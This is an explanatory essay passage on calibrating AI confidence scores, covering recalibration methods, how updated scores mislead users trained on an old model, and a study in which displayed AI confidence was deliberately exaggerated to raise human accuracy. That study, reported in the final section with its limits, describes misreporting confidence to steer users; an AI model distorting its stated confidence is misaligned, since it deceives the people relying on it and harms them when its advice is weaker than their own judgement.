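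Banks face the same choice when they sort borrowers into rating grades. According to *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, a bank can set the grade boundaries to keep each grade's probability of default constant over time, or to keep good borrowers spread across the grades in the same proportions. A loan officer who has learned a grade's default rate needs the bank to keep the probability of default constant.

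### Recalibration before release

A supplier that wants predictions scored at 80% to be right 80% of the time can correct the scores before release, using cases with known answers. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the number that makes the corrected scores best fit those cases. Dividing by a number above 1 moves scores towards 50%. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, which can also shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression fits a rising series of steps without assuming any particular shape.

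The choice of correction matters because several corrections can agree at one score and differ at others. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the answers it scores at 90%. The supplier could turn 90% into 70% by either subtracting 1.35 from every logit or dividing every logit by 2.6. But subtracting would also turn 99% into 96% and 60% into 28%, while dividing would turn 99% into 85% and 60% into 54%. To tell which correction is right, the supplier needs cases with known answers at those other scores.

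Those cases have to come from the population that will use the model. In experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, a correction fitted to undamaged images helped much less on badly damaged ones. Collecting outcomes at a new hospital takes time, and an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points needs roughly 320 outcomes at each score.

If only the frequency of a disease has changed, a supplier can adjust the scores with Bayes' rule without knowing the outcomes for individual scores, but it must know the new frequency. By Berlin's formula, a programme in which 2% of people have the disease must test about 3,200 of them to estimate that share to within a quarter of its value. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* tests a similar shortcut, which shifts every score's logit by the logit of the observed frequency minus the logit of the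 average score. If the average score is 4% and the event occurs in 2% of cases, a score of 10% becomes about 5%. The shift changes neither the order of the cases nor any error in the slope.

When the old model was well calibrated, recalibrating its successor also keeps it compatible with what users have learned. If answers scored at 80% were right 80% of the time before the update and still are, users have nothing to relearn. But calibrating the successor to a badly calibrated model makes its scores differ in meaning from the ones users learned.

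### When better calibration misleads experienced users

Suppose an old model reports 90% confidence on answers that are right 70% of the time. A user has learned to discount its scores, with a baseline trust b of −1.35 and a sensitivity w of 1, so she correctly reads 90% as 70%. The supplier then releases a model that correctly reports 70% on such answers. She applies the same discount, which lowers logit(0.7) from 0.85 to −0.50, a probability of about 38%. If she is right 60% of the time on her own, she will reject advice that would have raised her accuracy by ten percentage points.

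| New model's score and true accuracy | What the experienced user believes |
|---|---|
| 60% | 28% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 99% | 96% |

She will ignore advice scored between 60% and 85%, although all of it is better than her own judgement. A newcomer who takes the scores at face value will do better.

An ideal observer could tell 70% accuracy from 38% after about 14 outcomes. The user may take much longer, because she may never learn that the answers she overruled were right. The example also assumes that she applies one discount to the whole scale, as in Li and Steyvers's model. If the old model scored nearly all its answers around 90%, she has no experience with scores of 70% and might take them more seriously than the table suggests.

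### Preserving the old meaning or announcing the new one

The supplier could spare her the relearning by displaying the new model's scores on the old scale. It would add 1.35 to each logit, so that an answer with a 70% chance of being right again appeared as 90%. Experienced users would know to read that 90% as 70%, but newcomers would take it literally. A newcomer who is right 60% of the time alone would follow advice that is right as little as 28% of the time. Every later release would have to overstate its confidence in the same way, and fewer people would benefit as experienced users left.

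Experienced users have not all learned the same thing. Some of Li and Steyvers's participants never learned what the scores meant, and people who get no feedback, like those in the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, cannot learn how much to discount the scores. A supplier who preserves the old scale therefore helps only users who learned it well. Relabelling also cannot help if the new model's scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

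The better choice depends on who or what uses the score. Berlin's approach suits software that blocks every item above 0.5, because the software will not adjust when a supplier announces a change. It suits a screening programme with a fixed cut-off for much the same reason. It also misleads nobody in these cases, because the scores are not presented as probabilities of being right. When a product shows a person "90%" as the chance that an answer is right, the accurate number seems the better choice, and the supplier should announce the change.

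The announcement has to persuade people to stop discounting the AI's scores, and the experiments with city photographs suggest that this is difficult. Participants who learned that their AI was underconfident still used it too little. Changing the format might help more than a sentence of explanation. A supplier could replace percentages with statements such as "right in 7 of 10 similar cases", so that the new scores look different from the ones users had learned to discount. Biswas and colleagues' participants dropped more than half of what they believed about an AI when the task visibly changed, which is some reason to expect that a visible change in the scores would weaken old habits. The screen could also show the score the old version would have given for a few months after the update. No published experiment appears to have compared these options.

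### Distorting scores on purpose

All of this assumes that calibrated scores are worth showing once users have adjusted to them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people use even well-calibrated advice badly, and that a system might get better results by distorting its scores to suit how people use them.

Their participants made choices between two options about paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. They marked an answer on a slider, saw the AI's advice and could then move the slider. The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated. People moved the slider only about half the time, although the advice was usually better than their own answers. From several thousand such responses, the researchers trained a model of how people react to advice,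 and used it to choose the distortion that should make their final answers best:

logit(displayed confidence) = α · logit(original confidence) + β

Here the confidence is the probability of the recommended answer, so it is never below 50%, and the recommendation itself never changes. With α at 1 and β at 0, the display shows the confidence unaltered. With β at 1, a pure guess (50%) appears as 73%. The researchers chose a distortion that made the advice look more confident.

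They then recruited 50 new people for each task and randomly gave each person either the honest or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on city photographs. The combined American and British results are unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that calibrated scores do not always lead to the best decisions when people use a system briefly, get no feedback and underrate advice that is better than their own judgement.

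The study by Vodrahalli and colleagues is much weaker evidence about people who use a system for months. Its participants never learned whether individual answers were right, and Vodrahalli and colleagues assume that people react the same way throughout. With feedback, people can learn to correct for exaggeration, as Li and Steyvers's participants did within 50 trials. A supplier whose users learn this way would have to exaggerate more and more to get the same effect. If it stopped exaggerating, its users would still discount its scores, like the user who reads an honest 70% as 38%.

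The best distortion also depends on the users and the task. At the start of Li and Steyvers's experiment, participants had a b of about 0.6 and a w of about 0.7. For them to believe the true probability, α would have to be about 1.4 and β about −0.9. The AI would then understate its confidence, showing 59% for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants, however, did better when the AI overstated its confidence.

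Exaggerating an AI's confidence helps users less as the model gets worse, and can eventually do harm. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, exaggeration raised people's final accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, by 1.9 points at 79% and by 0.7 at 75%. If the decline continued at the same rate, the benefit would disappear at about 73%, which is close to what people achieved alone on the easier tasks. Below that, exaggerated confidence would persuade people to give up answers that were better than the advice. The exaggeration would work longest on users who never learn whether the advice was right, because users who get feedback would learn to discount it. Users without feedback would also be the last to find out that an update had made the advice worse.

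Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead the user and say their methods are currently unsuitable for practical use. They suggest that a sufficiently accurate model of each user could make the approach workable. That model would have to account for what each person had learned from every earlier version of the AI, and the supplier would need to refit it whenever the AI changed.
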